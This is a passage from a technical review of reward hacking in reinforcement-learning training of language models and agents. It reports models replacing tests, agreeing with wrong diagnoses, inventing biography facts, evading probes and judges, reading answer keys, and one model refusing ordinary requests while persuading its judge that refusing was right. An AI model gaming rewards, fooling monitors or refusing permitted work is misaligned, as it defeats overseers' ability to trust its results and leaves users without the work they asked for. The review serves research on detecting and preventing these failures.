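When Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, four of the ten runs still hacked. Screening should be safest with perfect labels, because no hack then contributes to training.

The cause was that a response counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward. The model therefore got into the habit of replacing the tests, and began to do so on problems it could not solve. Screening out the hacks gave the model no reason to avoid them. A penalty would have made them less likely and, because all these responses replaced the tests, would have weakened that habit too.

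The same researchers had run a smaller benchmark of interventions in December 2025, with three seeds and 200 steps per setup, and its results were more encouraging. With perfect labels, hacking stayed at about zero under a penalty and at 0.9% under screening. Penalties generally suppressed hacking better than screening, but screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance at the same accuracy. An LLM judge that was only about 50% accurate during training still kept hacking from spreading when used for a penalty, but the model hacked in two of the three runs that used the judge for screening.

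Several differences probably explain why a penalty from an LLM judge looked much better in 2025. The earlier judge's prompt listed the kind of cheating that the loophole allowed, and the judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, compared with 67% for the later one. The probe, too, was trained on hacks from the same task. Training was half as long, which left less time for hacking to emerge. And with only three seeds, a failure that happens in, say, a third of runs would be missed about 30% of the time.

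The benchmark also showed a danger of screening with an inaccurate judge. In one run, the probe came to flag more than half of the responses. The few hacks it missed then made up a large part of the remaining responses, and hacking spread within a few steps. Screening by GPT-4o's side-effect verdicts in AgentRewardBench would have removed 77% of the runs, which is well into the range where this can happen.

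### Easier problems and more capable judges

Wong and colleagues made two easier problem sets by changing the mix of problems, which raised the untrained model's success rate from 20% to 38% and 49%. Without any penalty, the model learned to hack in 60% of runs on the easiest set, compared with all runs on the hardest. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average, and the models that did hack retained more coding ability. Training for another 400 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

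Trying pays more when the model often succeeds, but that can't be the whole explanation. Without a penalty a hack earns 3.5 on any problem, which is always at least as good as an honest attempt. The way GRPO scales rewards matters as well. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where each problem got eight attempts and an accepted answer earned 1, the advantage of an accepted answer was

advantage = √(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

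where q is the share of the eight attempts that the judge accepted. If a hack is the only accepted answer, its advantage is 2.47. If five honest answers are accepted too, it is 0.54. A hack on a hard problem thus has several times the influence on training. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven had exploitation on the hard problems alone and none on the easy problems alone.

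The effect of a more capable judge is striking because its measured accuracy was no higher. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost identical error rates before training:

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Coding performance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 19.4% |

GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy than the other judge as the model adapted to it. A test on a fixed set of responses could not have revealed this difference, because those responses came from models that had never trained against either judge. The mismatch between accuracy and resistance to exploitation was even clearer in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. In Wong and colleagues' tests, letting a judge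 reason before answering improved Qwen3 235B but not GLM 5.1.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They lowered the cutoff to catch more hacks and replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones. For LLM judges they also switched to a more capable model, and for probes they used screening instead of a penalty.

In the medical task, the model answered questions from patients, who suggested a correct diagnosis in half of the questions and a wrong one in the other half. Matching a physician's answer scored 1.0, and agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion scored 0.5. The model still learned to agree too often, even though the honest answer always scored higher. In the biography task, the reward gave detail twice the weight of truth, and the model learned to invent facts.

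| Task | Plain version | Improved version, change in hacking compared with no judge or probe |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, LLM judge | some reduction | −23.2 points, no loss of performance |
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points, 1.2 points of performance lost |
| Biography, LLM judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biography, probe | no reduction | −9 points |

Both improved medical versions reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did so even though, in tests, it caught 75% of hacks and wrongly flagged 48% of honest answers. A grader too unreliable to show that any particular response is a hack can still be good enough for screening, provided enough honest responses remain for the model to learn from.

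The 86-point drop overstates how much the biographies improved. With the improved judge, an average of 32% of the claims in a biography were supported by the reference text, compared with 11% without a judge and 49% for a model trained with balanced rewards. The researchers' definition of hacking required a correctness score below 20%, so a model could stop hacking and still make up most of its claims. Not every improvement helped on biographies, where easier prompts and screening made the probe slightly less effective. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

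### A score near zero

A developer who watches only the score being penalised may not notice any of these failures. Zhou and Tao demonstrated this in October 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B. The model could see only one of the tests for each programming problem. Its code counted as hacking if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

The researchers trained against scores from a probe and from two measures of how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer. The idea was that a model planning to cheat has its answer ready almost at once. One measure checked five points in the reasoning and the other checked one. They did not train against an LLM judge because the one they tried failed an entry test, separating hacks from honest solutions no better than guessing.

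| Score penalised | Seed | Median score after training | Responses that hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Five points | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| Five points | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| One point | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| One point | 1 | 0 | 13% |
| One point | 2 | 0 | 9% |

Runs of the same method differed only in their seed, and every run had a median score of zero, yet hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. Average scores were no more informative, since with the single-point measure the run with the most hacking had the lowest average. Three seeds per method are enough to show that runs with the same median score can hack at very different rates, but too few to estimate how often this happens.

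The probe failed because its designers had tested it at the end of the model's code, but the training software read it at a later position, after some added text. There its scores were almost exactly zero from the first recorded step, which by themselves would have suggested that the model wasn't hacking, but all three runs hacked.

Only the hidden tests distinguished the good runs from the bad ones. A penalty therefore needs a second way to measure the behaviour, one that is not part of the reward. Cursor's editing rate served this purpose when Composer began asking needless questions.

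### Penalties that kept hacking low

Some penalties have worked well. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems with three known ways to cheat the tests. Beforehand, they had another model write examples of cheating and honest work, and built a monitor to tell the two apart from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations as it read the examples. They kept the monitor fixed during training. The model lost points for each token the monitor flagged, and a response with many flags lost its reward for passing the tests.

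With the monitor, hacking stayed low in all three seeds for 720 steps, twice as long as the training that had produced frequent hacking without it. The models trained with it also solved more held-out problems legitimately than the untrained model or the models trained without a penalty. A simple linear probe did about as well as the more elaborate monitor.

How the penalty was applied during training affected how long the monitor stayed useful. In a separate test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the monitor's score, instead of subtracting points from the reward. By step 720, the monitor no longer detected known examples of hacking, whereas it still detected nearly all of them after training with the reward penalty.

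*hacktrace* (2026) reports a similar success with a monitor that reads internal activations. Plain GRPO left Qwen3-14B cheating in 95.9% of the responses that passed the visible tests, and a penalty based on the monitor cut this to 4.0%. The penalty was large, up to 10 points against a reward of 1 for passing, so high dominance doesn't always end in failure. A separate run instead based the penalty on a simpler monitor that used word frequencies. That monitor's AUROC for telling cheating from honest work fell from 0.96 to 0.14, far worse than guessing, and cheating returned to 46% of passing responses. The activation monitor, which was not part of that run's reward, would have flagged 96% of those cheats.

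The designers of these monitors knew fairly precisely what cheating would look like, an advantage that the plain judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments lacked. On 553 responses from a model that hacked, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor missed none of the hacks and raised 14 false alarms. Wong and colleagues also suppressed hacking once they trained a probe on hacks from the same task, though the activations still shifted when they used the probe with new seeds. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), flat penalties kept hacking below 20% and preserved performance on the real task, but applying them required knowing whether the model had truly hacked. So penalties work when the signal is accurate, but it is much less certain how well they work when the judge has only a general description of the fault.

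### What carries over to side effects and loops

Judges of side effects usually have only a general description to work from, and they make more errors than the judge that failed here. The gap between recall and false-positive rate (higher is better) was 0.64 for Qwen3 235B on the coding task, against about 0.15 for GPT-4o and between 0.26 and 0.64 for Opus 5.5 on side effects. Side-effect judges' mistakes are also likely to follow patterns, so simulated judges with random errors are a poor guide to how a side-effect penalty would perform.

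But most side effects gain an agent less reward than these hacks. Replacing the tests raised the model's chance of a reward from about 35% to nearly 100%. Buying four extra products doesn't help an agent buy a phone charger, so it loses no reward by stopping, and even a weak penalty favours doing so. The danger is greater with workarounds such as Claude Mythos 5's unpaid database queries. If the agent can't complete the task any other way, the side effect is worth the whole reward for success, just as a hack is on a problem that the model can't solve.

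The results on difficulty apply directly to these cases. A developer should include enough tasks that the agent can complete within the rules, so that a harmful success is rarely the only success in its group. When the agent can't complete a task within the rules, an honest report that it had to stop should receive a higher reward than the average workaround gets after penalties.

Perfect screening failed because its definition of a hack covered only completed ones, and a side-effect judge can have the same gap. If the judge flags an unwanted purchase only when the payment goes through, runs in which the card was declined stay in the training data, and the agent can still learn from them to attempt such purchases. Flagging attempts as well would close this gap but cause more false alarms. Results on the medical task suggest that screening can tolerate many false alarms, though GPT-4o's false-positive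 rate of 76% is well above the probe's 48%.

It is harder to decide whether the judge should see the agent's reasoning. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a reward for tool-using agents in which the judge sees the full trajectory, including reasoning and tool calls, so that it can penalise an unsafe step even if the final answer looks fine. But only the judge's score, worth up to 3 points, measures whether the agent did the task. The rest of the reward is up to 2 points for correct formatting and a small deduction for length. Baker and colleagues' result suggests keeping the reasoning out of the penalty, although Wong and colleagues cite later work in which judging only the outputs also made reasoning less revealing. Giving the judge a log of changes instead, as APEX-Agents does, would avoid having to choose.

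A fixed rule can sometimes replace the judge. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by whether it only reads data, changes data in a way that can be corrected, or does something irreversible such as sending an email. Software then replays the agent's calls and checks that the user confirmed every irreversible action and that the agent did not repeat an action such as creating an event. This catches some side effects and loops without a judge that the agent could exploit, but it can't detect confirmed actions that were unnecessary.

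Kovalenko and Redchych used these checks to select training examples rather than as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Training on good examples raised Qwen3-4B's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. Additional training against verified bad actions did not further improve its performance on new tasks. The model learned to ask for confirmation, but this carried over only partly to tools it had not seen, apparently because it had tied the habit to particular tool names.

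Loops are easier to penalise, since judges already recognise them well and software can count repeated actions. They can still be a form of reward hacking when the reward gives partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps of a calculation to get credit for them again. Its remedy has a judge flag circular reasoning and subtracts 0.3 from the reward if the model doesn't reach the right answer. The total reward can't fall below zero, however, so a response that has earned 0.2 loses only 0.2. This is enough to remove credit gained by repetition, but a web agent stuck on a disabled button has usually earned no reward, so its loop would go unpenalised under the same floor.

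## Whether stronger judges hold up when an agent optimises for their score

A stronger judge is the obvious remedy for the failures in the previous section. In tests by Wong and colleagues, one judge held up better than another with the same measured accuracy, apparently because it was a more capable model. How much a stronger judge helps depends on how hard the agent optimises for the judge's score. Most experiments on this question use models that answer questions or write text, not agents that operate tools, so they provide only indirect evidence about side effects and loops.

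### Quality peaks while the score keeps rising

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how true quality changes as a language model optimises for a judge's score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a judge with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model for a small judge's score. That score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

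They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the judge picks the one it scores highest, so no weights change. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in true quality over the original model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original model's, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs. α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own α and β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

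Best-of-n quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, where R = α² ÷ 4β. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = 2 and R = 1, which means choosing among about 147 responses:

| Responses to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the first 16 responses bring 90% of the possible benefit. (Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 responses to test a formula they had fitted on 1,000 or fewer.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

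Larger judges had a smaller β. In the example, halving β doubles the best achievable quality and moves the peak to about 24 million responses, far more than anyone would sample. A stronger judge therefore helps a lot, but the formulas still have a peak for any β above zero, and that peak isn't visible in the judge's own score. Penalising the model for moving away from its original outputs had the same effect as stopping early. Retraining the judge on fresh outputs should help more. Retraining it k times adds β × d × log k to the final quality under the reinforcement-learning formula, if α and β stay the same.

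*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences without a separate judge. But Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, and that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

### A gold standard that the model also fooled

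In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with newer models. Their gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had been trained on the gold standard's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models with GRPO against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

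Most of the trained models ended up with close to the maximum score from their own judge. What the gold standard made of them depended on the kind of judge. The agreement figures measure how closely each judge matched the gold standard on a fixed test, with 100 as perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
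| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold standard's rubrics | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning not learned from the gold standard | 86.0 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | keeps rising |

Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the fall in gold-standard score and raised its peak, much as in 2022, but every size eventually failed. Reasoning seemed to solve the problem. Accuracy can't explain why, since the 4B reasoning judge that worked agreed with the gold standard less than the 14B non-reasoning judges that failed. More reasoning also helped, as judges that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict led to better gold-standard scores than those that wrote 43 or 200.

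However, the highest-scoring outputs were worthless. The gold-standard scores had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the highest-scoring model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently refused ordinary requests and spent the rest of the response persuading the judge that refusing was right. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn about this pattern did not help. The same outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, which compares responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The models trained from Qwen did not reach the same level, so this outcome depends partly on the starting model.

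The small judges needed the gold standard's reasoning to produce this result, which suggests that they had learned what sways its scores as well as its criteria for good work. A model that learned to sway a small judge could then sway the gold standard too. When a developer checks a judge against a related, stronger one, the two may therefore agree because the same tactics work on both rather than because the output is good.

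For side-effect penalties, this is the earlier problem of an agent that avoids flags by doing nothing, but here the agent also persuades the judge that doing nothing was right. A log of its changes would show no side effects, so only a separate check of whether it completed the task would reveal the failure.

### Why the more accurate judge can be the worse teacher

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor predictor of how much a model can learn from it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how judges gave their verdicts and measured both accuracy and how much models learned in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion.

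Training with a judge's ratings produced a better model than training with its true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with verdicts in all four settings that Zhang and colleagues checked. Most differences between the trained models were small, and some were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

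Ties probably explain the result. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight responses to a question score 0.8, and the other two score 0.6 and 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs (54%) are tied. GRPO gives the six tied responses the same advantage, even if one is much better than the rest. If all eight scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, and the share of completely tied groups in seven.

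There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Accuracy depends only on whether a judge ranks responses correctly, so a judge that gives every good response 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 is perfectly accurate. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that such a judge can still make training extremely slow. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

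(variance of the judge's scores)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The variance also depends on the model in training, because a judge may separate one model's typical responses well and another's hardly at all. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge a small gap between scores, but it can't separate equal ones.

A severity rating would let training distinguish a stray bookmark from an unwanted purchase, which a yes-or-no side-effect flag scores the same. But giving tied runs different scores only helps if the differences are real, because GRPO enlarges mistaken differences as much as real ones.

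Asking about all the criteria in one call uses less compute, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and left more groups completely tied. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list. AgentRewardBench's judge also answers its four questions in a single call, so separate calls might improve its side-effect verdicts.

### Optimising for a judge without changing weights

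A system can optimise for a judge's score without any training by generating several answers and keeping the one the judge prefers, a method called best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues had judges choose among 4 to 40 answers, and the chosen answer beat a single attempt in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. One round of revision based on the judge's feedback also helped in all eight settings. Having the judge select partly written answers for the model to continue worked less reliably, and with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions it did worse than a single attempt. These methods optimise only modestly for the judge's score. The final grader used the same kind of criteria as the judges, so its scores would not have reflected faults that the criteria left out.

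A model that repeatedly revises its work in response to a score can raise the score without improving the work. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because it resembles reward hacking in training but happens within the text that the model is reading. In a 2024 experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement. Engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic, a side effect that the score did not count.

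Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that optimising for a judge's score can lower even the quality the judge is meant to measure. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times, with another copy of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while human readers thought the essays had got worse by the last revision. A third copy, which saw each essay without its earlier drafts, gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. The gap between judge and humans was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts.

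This suggests that an easy precaution when steering an agent is to have a judge that has not seen the earlier warnings or revisions check the result. GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem, but *COBALT* (2026) still reports considerable in-context reward hacking in recent models when they revise code in response to faulty tests.

### Prompts tuned against a judge

When a system rewrites an agent's standing instructions to raise a judge's score, any damage carries over to every later run instead of ending with the current one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of this kind of rewriting in production, mostly for agents that review contracts. One model proposed changes to the agent's prompt, and the system kept the versions that scored best.

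In one case, the judge favoured certain legal terms, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. In another case, a data error labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the contract, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

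Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 repositories. Four rounds of clearer definitions, stricter rules and added verification steps did not increase exact agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the final judge matched only three more repositories than the original one, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 settings, so testing both orders makes sense.

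The production system now surrounds its judge with five kinds of deterministic check, meaning fixed rules that no argument can sway:

1. Agents under test run in a sandbox without access to stored answers. Some earlier agents had read the answer key and scored 100% on a test where the same agent scored 68.1% without it.
2. The models that diagnose faults and propose changes have no tools and can't apply anything themselves.
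3. Software limits the size of each change, rejects instructions to use forbidden tools and confirms that the output format still works. The judge can't overrule a rejection.
4. The optimiser never sees a reserved set of test cases or the results on them. A separate coordinating agent tracks the overall pass rate on this set, to catch changes that help only on the cases the optimiser has seen.
5. Some test cases have no honest solution, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

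The system also reruns the tests after each change and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals. Six involved changes that the judge had approved but made the agent worse, one of which cut its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total slightly overstates how well the checks worked, because two rejections came from a mismatch between the limit given to the optimiser and the one the software enforced, and another entry is an early incident that only a human audit caught.

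Rerunning the tests would not have caught the legal terms, because the terms raised the pass rate. The reserved cases would probably have missed them too if the same judge scored those explanations. The agent's accuracy at finding faulty clauses reveals the trick, and software can measure that accuracy against human labels without using a judge. Fixed rules also miss whatever their designers did not anticipate, and an optimiser that gets several attempts can learn what the judge will approve.

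The unsolvable test case would also work well for side effects. A developer could include a task that an agent can't complete within the rules, such as retrieving a record from a database it isn't allowed to use. An agent that reports success must have either broken the rules or made a false claim.

### The case for a better judge

The best evidence that a better judge is enough comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria. The other was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy,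 according to its judge, and counted how many all three panel members rejected:

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the strong judge, mistakes remained but did not accumulate. A separate medical benchmark showed the same difference. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Each result comes from a single training run.

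A stronger judge can hold up without being perfect, as long as the model can't learn to trigger its remaining errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated rewards and concluded that whether a model can learn to exploit the errors matters more than how often they occur. One of those studies, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. In another study, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before.

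Optimising for a judge's score can still make answers worse when the judge applies its instructions correctly but the instructions leave something out. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier panel compare the model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the loss of overall quality by more than half, but the strong judge couldn't penalise faults that no criterion mentioned.

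Combining several judges doesn't solve this either, since they all get the same instructions and tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

An agent's reward for completing its task has the same gap. Asking the judge about side effects fills it, but even strong judges get this kind of question wrong. In a third of the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the judge accepted a criterion with several parts after finding only some of them, and the stronger judge made these mistakes in about the same proportion as the weaker one. The side-effect question also has two parts: whether an action was unnecessary and whether it changed anything. A developer could ask about each part in a separate call and have software flag the run only if both answers are yes.

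## Why agents loop, and what gets them out

Detecting a loop is easier than ending one. GPT-4o detected about 97% of the looping runs in AgentRewardBench, and simple software can detect many loops by counting repeated actions. But an agent told that it is repeating itself often repeats the same action again. The causes are partly how language models use the text in their context and partly how developers train them.

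### Loops that start in the context

A language model chooses its next action after reading the history of the run, and small models tend to copy whichever action appears there most often. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 models in a game with ten buttons, each with a different average payout. They filled the history with random presses and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time.

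The larger model was instead too greedy. It settled early on the best button it had found, and in 50 presses it tried only about 65% of the buttons. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still pressed the button that had given the best results so far. A written warning may therefore change what an agent writes about its situation without changing what it does.

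Failed actions are a special case, because the history contains both the action and the news that it failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this record discourages a model from trying the same tool call again:

corrective gain = log(probability of the failed call before the attempt) − log(probability after the failure is on record)

The gain should be positive, but it was negative for all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying a call that was now in their context, so a clearer error message would have made little difference.

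Gumaan constructed the failing calls in that experiment by altering correct ones, so the models would rarely have made them unprompted. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), a follow-up with board games and puzzles, separated moves the model was unlikely to make from moves it favoured. Recording a move as a failure made it more likely if it had been very unlikely before, and less likely if the model had strongly favoured it. The model still repeated 38% of the strongly favoured moves when it always chose its most probable output. An agent in a loop is usually repeating a move it chose itself, so recording the failure probably helps, but not enough. In one family of models, the copying effect was present before any fine-tuning, and a later training stage that teaches the model to prefer better answers to worse ones removed most of it.

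Models that reason at length before answering can also get stuck while reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that larger models loop less, and that small models trained to imitate a large one loop often even when the large one rarely does. They trace the loops to gaps in what the model has learned, and describe two mechanisms. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises one as risk aversion, where the model avoids a correct step because it is harder. The other is that a model's errors tend to persist, so it keeps choosing the same few wrong steps.

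A stable environment makes looping worse, because the agent keeps getting nearly the same input. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model had to open a mechanical puzzle box by moving its joints in the right order. With moderate noise in its observations, the model looped less and solved the puzzle more often.

### Loops that training creates

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more repetitive even when nobody rewards repetition. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on a gambling game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and WebShop. Training went well on WebShop, but on the simpler tasks performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In the gambling game, the model began with varied reasoning about its options and ended up writing almost the same few sentences every time.

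In what Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap, training reinforces a line of reasoning that happened to earn a reward. The model then produces that reasoning more often, so the next batch of training data contains less of anything else. This is repetition across runs rather than a loop within one run, but a model that has lost variety probably also has fewer alternatives to try when it gets stuck.

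Warning signs usually appeared before the collapse. In Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. In the gambling game, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while the average reward kept rising until step 120. In Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so the spread provided no early warning. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, declined steadily in healthy training and often changed erratically before a collapse. The last sign was a sudden spike in the size of the gradient, which determines how much the weights change, and runs rarely recovered after it.

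Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by training only on the tasks where attempts differed most in reward. They tested this in Frozen Lake with PPO, which was also used in SafeLife and estimates expected rewards with a second network instead of a group average. Keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model and letting the probability of a good action rise by more in each update also helped.

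Judge errors complicate this remedy. If every attempt in a group succeeds without causing harm but the judge wrongly flags one, the rewards differ, and the filter keeps a group that provides no useful training signal. Filtering on differences in task reward alone avoids this, but it also discards groups where every attempt succeeded and only some caused harm.

Entropy can also look healthy when the model's reasoning has become useless. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found models whose reasoning varied between attempts but hardly depended on the task. To detect this, they calculate which of 64 prompts was most likely to have produced a given piece of reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, this method identifies the right one only one time in 64. A measure based on this had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were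 slightly negative. An agent whose reasoning barely depends on its input would be slow to notice that a button isn't working.

### Why training may fail to remove a repeated action

The usual explanation for loops after training is that a reward for success also reinforces the wasted clicks in a successful run. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, argue that this can't be the whole story, because wasted actions also occur in failed runs, and more often. Suppose an agent takes a flawed action with probability q, and the action raises its chance of failure by r. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation,

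expected advantage = q × (success rate with the action − average success rate) = −r × q × (1 − q)

This is negative for any harmful action that the agent takes in only some attempts, so training should discourage the action. The correction is strongest when q is one half. It fades as q approaches 1, because almost every attempt then includes the action and few are left without it for comparison.

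Liu and colleagues argue that flawed actions persist because of what they call gradient coupling. Consecutive steps of an agent's run look almost the same to the model, and there are few actions to choose from. An update that makes a good action more likely at one step therefore also makes similar actions more likely at other steps, including bad ones. They confirmed this effect in ALFWorld by training on a single step and measuring how the model's probabilities changed at others.

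The spillover works like a constant push in favour of the flawed action. With r at 0.1 and a push of 0.012, values chosen only for illustration, the result depends on where the action starts:

| Probability of the flawed action | Correction | Push | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.012 | rises |
| 14% | 0.012 | 0.012 | steady |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.012 | falls |
| 86% | 0.012 | 0.012 | tipping point |
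| 95% | 0.005 | 0.012 | rises |

An action that starts below 86% settles at about 14%, and one that starts above 86% takes over. Liu and colleagues call the range above 50% the danger zone because the correction weakens there, but in this example it is still strong enough to keep the action from taking over until 86%.

Repeated actions are likely to survive training because one wasted click seldom ruins a run, so r is small, and copying from the context can make q very high. Liu and colleagues found that the model's confidence in repeated actions didn't fall during GRPO training, and that a growing share of its repetitions were actions it chose in at least five of ten trials.

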